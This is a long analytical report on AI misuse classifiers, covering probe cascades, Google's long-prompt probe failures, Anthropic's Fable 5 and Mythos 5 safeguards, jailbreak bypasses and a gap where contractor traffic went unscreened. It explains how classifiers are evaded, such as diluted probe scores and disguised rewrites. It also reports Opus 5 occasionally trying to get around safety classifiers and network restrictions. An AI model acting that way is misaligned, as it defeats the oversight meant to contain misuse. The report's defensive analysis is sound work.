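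With a nearly free first stage and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the cost is about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units. The earlier cascade cost 0.433 units, so this is about the eightfold reduction the researchers report. Based on the recorded attacks, it had seemed that a probe-led cascade could cost 100 times less than running the Haiku classifier on everything. The 5.5% rate gives a saving of about 18 times, which is a more realistic guide to what a company would pay.

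The probe also adds little delay, because it uses activations the model has already produced. In the 2025 analysis, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that with a two-stage design, only the minority of requests that are escalated have to wait for a second model.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic measured the production system's flag rate in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for all four systems. The 95% Poisson intervals are calculated from the published counts, assuming each vulnerability is an independent event.

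| System | Compute, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
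| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving is about 29-fold compared with the last-generation system.

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates that the system would add roughly 1% compute if it ran on Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The two percentages are for different guarded models, and the new system would add more than 1% to Sonnet 4.5, which takes less compute to run than Opus 4. Combined with the table, the 1% figure suggests that the last-generation system would have added about 29% on Opus 4 traffic, or between 14% and 43% if "roughly 1%" means 0.5% to 1.5%. Anthropic has not published a number for this.

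The production system refuses 0.050% of traffic and the cascade refuses 0.036%, so some of the production system's resistance to attack may come from blocking more. A fair test would compare their robustness at the same refusal rate, but the researchers did not report one for the complete systems.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop had happened before the redesign, because the last-generation system in the table already refused only 0.073%, even though it used the same kind of paired classifiers as the 2025 version and covered more weapons. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap:

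- The 2025 system could refuse up to 5% of single-turn WildChat requests, while the last-generation system had a target of 0.1%.
- The 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.073% is a share of queries. If every conversation had five queries and flags were independent, 0.073% of queries would affect about 0.36% of conversations.

Compared with the 0.073%, the production system's refusals are about a third lower.

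The systems in the table were also calibrated differently. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier both had a target of 0.1% on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other, so the public test set is a poor guide to real users. For the cascade, the researchers applied the 0.1% target only to the second stage. The cascade should refuse less than that, because an exchange must trigger the first stage too before it is blocked. The researchers don't give a target for the production system. According to an appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but according to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the month in shadow. The rates may therefore cover different periods and different models' users.

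A shadow deployment can also miss how people react to being blocked. They may rephrase the request several times and trigger more flags, which doesn't happen when the classifier's output has no effect.

The evidence on robustness is weaker still. All four intervals overlap, and directly comparing the first and last systems is not much more decisive. If those two were equally hard to break, a result as favourable to the production system as one vulnerability out of 14 would occur about 15% of the time.

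Pooling the three newer systems gives a clearer result. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. A difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judging the answer together with its prompt helps, and it suggests that cutting compute did not bring back the old weakness. It doesn't establish that the probe made the system more robust than the cascade.

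Anthropic also changed the testing programme for the cascade and the production system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made serious attacks easier to develop or more worthwhile. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven but still counted as high-risk.

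The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, almost two a minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on each other. Sending more variations lowers the measured vulnerability rate without making the system any safer.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production system's first vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than for any other system. But that time comes from a single attack, while the last generation's is the fastest of 13, and the fastest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack.

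### When the first stage is wrong

An attack that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the Haiku classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about this risk in 2025, after finding that a cascade could slightly outperform its second stage alone on a fixed set of attacks. The two models made different errors, so the first stage removed more false positives than real attacks. The researchers said this advantage might not last against people who searched for prompts that the first stage always cleared.

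Anthropic has published arguments both for and against expecting probes to withstand attack. Its 2026 announcement argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output much more easily than its internal representations. The 2025 paper cautioned that probes might be less robust under direct attack, partly because they belong to the model being attacked, so a prompt that changes how Claude handles a request may also change the activations the probe depends on. Testers found one vulnerability in the production system in one campaign, a good record that favours the optimistic view but is too little evidence to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the experts who broke the cascade also tried the production system.

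*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how the failure can happen in a simpler kind of cascade. The researchers trained cheap classifiers on four public collections of attacks and tested them on five others. The classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless, so the cascade never escalated them to the expensive model. The cascade cost up to five times less than running the expensive model on every prompt, but much of that saving came from failing to escalate prompts that needed it.

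The 72% figure does not carry over to Anthropic's probe. The low-compute classifiers in that experiment relied mainly on the frequency of words and character strings, and they gave almost no weight to vocabulary absent from their training data. A model's activations also reflect what a text means. The probe could still fail by the same mechanism. A cascade handles uncertainty well because it sends doubtful cases to the better classifier, but it can't correct the first stage's confident errors unless it also checks some of the traffic that stage clears.

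### Long prompts and Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows one way a probe can be confidently wrong. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, using activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained them on 3,175 mostly short examples, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed somewhere in a large amount of ordinary code.

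The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt, and it missed 99.13% of the attacks in these long prompts. If 1,000 harmful tokens score 9 each and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack.

An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.88%. If each harmful token in the example got 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the weighted average would be about 8.2 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens but close to 0 in one of 900,000. In the longer prompt, the combined weight of the ordinary tokens would far exceed that of the harmful ones.

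Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution but causes false positives, because a few of a million harmless tokens will probably score high by accident. One probe of this type missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with more components flagged 82.14%.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

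score = max over *t* of (Σ α_j × v_j / Σ α_j), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at *t*.

Here v_j is the score of token *j* and α_j is its learned weight. Ten tokens must look suspicious together, much as in Anthropic's 16-token window, but the length of the rest of the prompt no longer dilutes their scores. The table compares this probe with alternatives, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself prompted to act as a classifier.

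| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
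| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The better design gets most of the benefit without that expense. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It found another version of taking the highest score, and its best probe performed about as well as the one the researchers selected.

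The highest-running-average method comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments, and its results on Gemini look poor. It flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's production probe uses every layer, applies smoothing during training and covers a different subject, so this is not a fair test of it. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that their training set-up, tuned for larger probes, hurt the performance of the linear ones. Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded attacks in their probe experiments to at most 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how the Anthropic probe handles prompts as long as those Google tested.

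Cybersecurity is also harder for a classifier than weapons, since a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to defend one. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests, 14 times the flag rate Anthropic reported for its CBRN system, and 6.71% of harmless security questions chosen to look like attacks. The Google researchers had tried to avoid such errors by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the threshold.

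No design reliably caught disguised harmful requests. The researchers had a language model rewrite such requests, and counted a rewrite as a successful attack only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, about twice as many as Flash. On already known jailbreaks the probe did better, missing 2.41% while Flash missed 8.74%. Neither type of classifier is consistently harder to fool, which counts against a general claim that probes are more robust but supports using the two together.

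Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears a request that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it can flag a request by itself. Kramár and colleagues report that the best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

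The cost figure of one-fiftieth is hard to reproduce. The researchers say the cascade consults Flash on 8% of requests, which by the cascade formula would cost about a twelfth as much as consulting it on every request. An appendix gives the share as 3%, which would cost about 1/33 as much. A figure of 1/50 is possible if the uncertain requests are shorter than average, which could easily be the case in a test where some prompts have a million tokens.

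Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the cyber-misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They do not say which design Google chose, how much traffic it flags or what a user sees after a flag. They report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they recommend measures aimed at users as well as requests.

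## Wider coverage of biology and cyber requests, 2026

By 2026, probes that needed little compute had made it practical to screen more subjects, and more capable models gave developers a reason to do so. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone, but its classifiers at first blocked almost all biology requests and a wide range of security work. When a classifier flags a request, an older Claude model usually answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed, and only vetted organisations can use it.

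The wider coverage reversed part of the earlier narrowing. In May 2025, Anthropic had aimed its classifiers at sustained work on biological weapons. A year later, Fable 5's classifiers also interrupted people who wanted help with lab results or schoolwork. Anthropic narrowed them again in August and November, but people doing professional biology research or offensive security work must still use a weaker model or get the company's approval.

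### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, which is much the same test as the ASL-3 threshold of May 2025. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop novel weapons. A well-funded team could then design, test and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

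Anthropic treats Mythos 5, like many earlier models, as having crossed CB-1, and responds with the same kind of narrow weapons classifiers.

CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

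With three teams on each side, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the two groups were equally good. The result therefore doesn't show that the generalists did better. It is evidence against the specialists having kept a large advantage, which is what matters for CB-2. All six teams used the model, so the graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it against teams without the model.

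Other results suggested that the model was less capable. In a trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, all five teams' plans had critical gaps. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It restricted biology requests anyway because it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons.

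Protecting against expert teams affects far more legitimate users than protecting against novices. A novice needs instructions for a known weapon, which few other people want. A team designing a new agent needs help with virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so does a drug company. Parts of the 2025 argument for release are also weaker against experts, because Anthropic had assumed an attacker who needed dozens of answers and could not tell which were correct. Experts can check answers themselves and may need help with only a few steps.

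Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, a successor released in November 2026, also stayed below CB-2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what result would have led to a different decision. In the newer exercise he quotes, graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, and no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless Anthropic states what would trigger CB-2, a biologist who depends on Claude cannot predict which new model will bring wider blocks.

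### What Fable 5 blocks

Fable 5 launched with the older weapons classifiers and four new kinds:

| Classifier | Coverage at launch | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Help with weapons, as on earlier models | Novices making known weapons |
| Biology and chemistry | Almost all biology requests | Expert teams developing novel weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Offensive work, including tasks that also have defensive uses | Cyberattacks |
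| Distillation | Attempts to train another model on Claude's answers | Copying of the model's abilities |
| AI development | Work such as building systems to train frontier models | Speeding up developers with weaker safeguards |

Anthropic also acted on cybersecurity before a model had reached its higher threshold. Its framework puts a model in Tier 1 if it can meaningfully assist attacks that use known techniques, and in Tier 2 if it can carry out whole operations alone and develop new methods for them. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but judged that its test results justified extra blocking. When given a set of crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model Anthropic offered to everyone.

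The cyber classifiers form a cascade that starts with a probe, like the one Cunningham and colleagues described. Anthropic weighted the training data towards tasks in which the model takes many steps using software tools, because it considers such tasks the route to widespread abuse.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company's earlier CBRN system flagged 0.05% of queries in shadow deployment, but the two figures are hard to compare because a session can contain many queries. If flags were independent, sessions would need about 100 queries each for a 0.05% rate per query to affect 5% of them. Because flags cluster, the sessions would have to be even longer. Fable 5's classifiers therefore probably flag much more than the older system did, unless its sessions are very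 long or the true share is far below 5%.

The classifier for AI development is much narrower. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, says the classifier affects about 0.03% of traffic.

### Attacks on the cyber classifiers

The classifiers caught almost all undisguised attack work. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They usually stopped a task partway through, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

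Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only Claude model. It had up to 400 turns for each short offensive task and could go back and retry after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks through Fable 5, compared with 57% through Opus 4.8 and 73% through Opus 4.7, each with its own default cyber safeguards. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so Anthropic does not regard the 5% success rate as a significant weakness.

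Human attackers had mixed results. A public reward programme run with Gray Swan produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one in about 1,000 hours, and none of the 2,000 submissions to a private programme for Fable 5 itself succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single offensive questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, got a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version.

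Differences in access may explain much of this. People in the reward programmes had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks in the usual way, and they couldn't go back after a block. Those in the public programme were also attacking Opus 4.8, protected by similar classifiers, rather than Fable 5. Their results are weak evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could do.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In the Institute's interim results, they fell short of that for single questions but prevented reliable completion of long tasks for at least two days. The Institute warns against treating these times as a measure of robustness, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

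### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to keep foreign nationals from using them but could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

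The dispute was about how well the safeguards, including the classifiers, worked. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past them, and the government learned of their report. The researchers had used this method to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. It says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

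If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak, meaning one that reaches only into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. This margin is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic argues that the extra width helps in such cases because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. That is a good argument for small failures, but a wide margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak.

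Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique, which it blocks in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) makes this figure its main point. Anthropic also says that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities.

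By Anthropic's own account, the repair took little away from attackers and made the model less useful to programmers. Its main benefit may have been to reassure the government, which lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had some reason to be cautious, because a bypass that became known within three days suggests that others exist, and nobody could know in advance that those would be equally harmless. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

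Governments and developers had no agreed way to tell a small jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
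- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

According to Anthropic, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion. The draft also gives weight to whether the attacker could have got the same help from another model, which rubric scores and lists of successful attacks leave out.

### When a weaker model answers

In Claude's web, desktop and mobile applications, a flagged request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Programmers who use the main API get only a refusal unless they write their own fallback or switch on the one Anthropic provides. At launch, the fallback model was Opus 4.8. By November, Opus 5 was answering flagged biology requests, while Opus 4.8 was still answering those about cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less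 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

How much a user loses from fallback depends on the task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In the Firefox test, they scored 8.8% and 88.4%. Someone who wants to confirm a known flaw therefore loses much less than someone who wants a working exploit. This is a strong argument for fallback over refusal, because fallback withholds the most capability where the stronger model adds the most danger.

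Some security researchers lose more than these scores suggest, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and may block their requests a second time. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for dual-use security work, but with access through its vetting scheme.

The safeguards limit professional biologists more. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, it acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Scores averaged over many sciences do not show this. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. The safeguards lower the score by less than one percentage point, although they send many of a virologist's requests to a weaker model.

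Fallback can also keep false positives out of the measured refusal rate. In a test with its classifiers and fallback turned on, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in the chat application, compared with 0.35% and 0.49% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic counts a refusal when the model declines to engage with a request, so a request that Opus 4.8 answered after a false alarm would presumably not count as one, even though the user did not get the model they had chosen. Developers who use fallback should therefore publish the share of harmless requests they reroute as well as the share they refuse.

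If a classifier fires dozens of steps into a long task, a different model has to finish the work or the program stops. The original model may also try to get around the block. In internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. Together with rarer attempts to access services illegitimately, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but each false positive in a long task creates another occasion for a model to attempt circumvention.

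The main risk of fallback is that a flagged request still gets an answer, so the protection depends on how much less capable the fallback model is. That gap shrinks as weaker models improve. Anthropic reports that on a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A company that updates its fallback model must either put stronger classifiers on it or accept that flagged users will get better help with each update. This may be why Anthropic still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although it has since released stronger Opus models.

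### Vetted users and two versions of one model

Trusted access removes some classifiers for approved users, as the 2025 exemptions did on a smaller scale. Mythos 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations that defend critical software. By November, organisations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that the life sciences program was invitation-only when Fable 5.1 came out in September.

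Approved users pay the same price per token as other users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But approved users have to spend time passing the vetting, and they give up some privacy because Anthropic by default keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. A company with confidential research may find that hard to accept. Students and independent researchers are still at a disadvantage, as they were in 2025.

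Wider access also increases the risk, already present with the 2025 exemptions, that a malicious person will use an approved account. Such a person may have an advantage over someone using a jailbreak, because an approved account gets full-quality answers. The developer then depends much more on monitoring, because fewer classifiers block that account's requests.

Anthropic's privacy arrangements complicate that monitoring. It is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers in the cyber scheme whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic will therefore have no stored record to examine for some users of its least restricted cyber model. Anthropic has vetted these customers, but anyone who stole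 a customer's key could also use the model without Anthropic storing their prompts or answers.

Another way to limit the danger is to restrict what a product does. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. According to Help Net Security, business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without joining the cyber scheme, but they can use the stronger model only for this defensive job. A customer could still scan somebody else's software in order to attack it, since a list of flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

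Selling one model under two levels of safeguards carries a further risk. If Anthropic had given the public only Opus 4.8, even the best jailbreak would have unlocked only that model's abilities. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could unlock Mythos 5's abilities, including its far higher success rate at writing exploits. Someone who stole the model would not face the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for instance through theft.

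The arrangement gives most Fable 5 users about the same performance as Mythos 5, because they want help with programming, office work or other subjects that the classifiers don't cover. The alternative was to restrict the model to people in the vetting schemes, as Anthropic had done with its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

OpenAI seems to offer different versions too. Anthropic's comparison table attributes the cybersecurity score in the GPT-6 Astra column to a model called GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to the accounts of users it has flagged. This spares most users the stricter treatment, but someone whose legitimate work keeps producing flags may lose help with other requests as well.

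### Complaints and corrections

Some of the complaints about Fable 5 concern requests that only look like security work. A developer writing for the vendor WaveSpeed described two blocked questions, one about the structure of a log format and the other about a years-old, fully patched vulnerability. This is one person's account on a company blog, but ALICE, one of the outside testers Anthropic hired, also found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

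The cyber classifiers also interfered with standard testing of programming ability. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic did not report a Fable 5 score for ProgramBench because the test involves reconstructing a compiled program, which triggers the classifiers. Customers comparing models for ordinary programming therefore had one fewer result to compare.

In August, Anthropic wrote that it had known the biology blocks would frustrate legitimate users, but had accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It consulted experts inside and outside the company when it rewrote the constitution. After the change, people asking about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons were supposed to see far fewer interruptions, and clinicians could get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

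Anthropic had already drawn a narrower line on cybersecurity for Opus 5, released in July. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of the model's system card, quotes the card's rule that anyone may ask for help finding vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. The distinction is sensible because people who write software have its source code and need to find the flaws in it, but it also blocks defenders who have to examine a program they did not write.

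The rule for Opus 5 also shows that whether a request is blocked depends on the model as well as the request. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had trained Fable 5's new classifier to block a technique for finding vulnerabilities, and it regarded such searches as ambiguous enough to block. A programmer who wants to check source code may therefore do better to start with Opus 5 than to ask Fable 5 and fall back to Opus 4.8.

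The table sets out the main changes and the effects that Anthropic reported.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | Over 99% of uses of the reported technique blocked, with more false positives in routine coding |
| July | Opus 5 permits vulnerability searches in source code | Classifiers trigger 85% less often |
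| 7 August | Fable 5 gets a retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 9 November | Launch of Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40% |

The two 85% figures describe different classifiers on different models. If Fable 5.1 triggered on biology about as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, the August and November cuts would together reduce biology fallbacks by about 91% (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 of the original remaining). This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two changes separately.

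The November figures also suggest which subject causes most of the blocks. If biology and cybersecurity accounted for all the blocks on Fable 5.1, and cybersecurity's share was c, then

0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55,

which gives c = 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks would have concerned cybersecurity, although the rounding in the published figures allows anything from roughly 60% to 90%. This fits the popularity of Claude among programmers, whose everyday work often touches on security. Biology may have fewer blocks only because fewer people ask about it, so the split doesn't show that biologists have less to complain about.

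The remaining blocks are likely to be the hardest to remove. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic can reduce false positives on lab results and log formats with a more accurate classifier, but not on penetration tests, where the legitimate request and the criminal one may be identical and only knowing who is asking would tell them apart.

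## Traffic the classifiers did not see, May 2025 to September 2026

Detection and flag rates describe only the traffic a classifier processes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers processed none of the traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. It had found no clear misuse in the transcripts, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed. A month later, it described biologists who had used resellers, weaker Claude models or other companies' models for work its classifiers were meant to block.

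### Eleven months without blocking or logging

AI developers pay contractors, many of them employed by outside vendors, to talk with a model and rate its answers, then use the results in training. Some of these contractors also do red-teaming.

Anthropic described the gap in its second Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so no harmful exchange reached the people who would normally review it. The only way to find one later was to search the raw transcripts.

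The missing logs probably help explain why the gap lasted so long. If a classifier stops blocking but still records its verdicts, as in a shadow deployment, staff can see harmful exchanges accumulate. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. Contractors don't behave like ordinary customers, so the real number could have been very different. But comparing the number of exchanges the models had answered with the number the classifiers had scored would have revealed a large discrepancy.

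Vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and it covers people with only basic technical training. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, someone who wanted a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. They would presumably still have had to get past the model's refusal training, but the job would have given them an excuse to try.

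### What the transcripts contained

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms in the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same systems and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62 with neither explanation.

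Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence that contractors with no reason to ask about weapons were not doing so. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, and Anthropic says an attacker could have hidden among them. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, and 19 of the 378 involved real misuse, there was about a one in five chance that the sample included none of the 19. Even if staff had read one of them, they might not have recognized the misuse, because a red-teamer who wants the answer types much the same questions as one who is just doing the job.

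The review was possible because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. If a similar failure affected customers whose agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data, there would be no transcripts to search.

### What Anthropic had claimed in February

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, about nine months after the gap opened. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic changed its rating for February to low and admitted that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The size of the change is hard to judge because the labels have no strict definitions, as *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out.

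Anthropic had considered coverage in February. It periodically took an inventory of its models across the different ways of reaching them, and regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that all three blocked the same content. This is a good test of whether the classifiers work on those three routes, but it can't detect a route that nobody has listed, or a flag set on real requests but not on the test prompts.

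Anthropic had also counted the people it deliberately exempted from the classifiers. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users were also exempt. Claude Gov, a version for people with US security clearances working on isolated government networks, had no fixed limit. Excluding Claude Gov, the contractors outnumbered the exempt users by nearly five to one. Anthropic had manually vetted the organisations with exemptions, but only the vendors had checked the contractors. Since November 2025, Anthropic had also limited access at large exempt organisations to employees who could show they needed it.

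Some of the February claims were compatible with the gap. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, a better record than its forecast of one day in every five to ten with such a jailbreak. It admitted that fixing the jailbreaks its testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. The classifiers were not running on the contractors' traffic, so contractors didn't need a jailbreak, and this record was not evidence about that traffic. Anthropic also expected that outages of the output classifiers would rarely let harmful answers through, and it considers such an outage somewhat worse than a public jailbreak.

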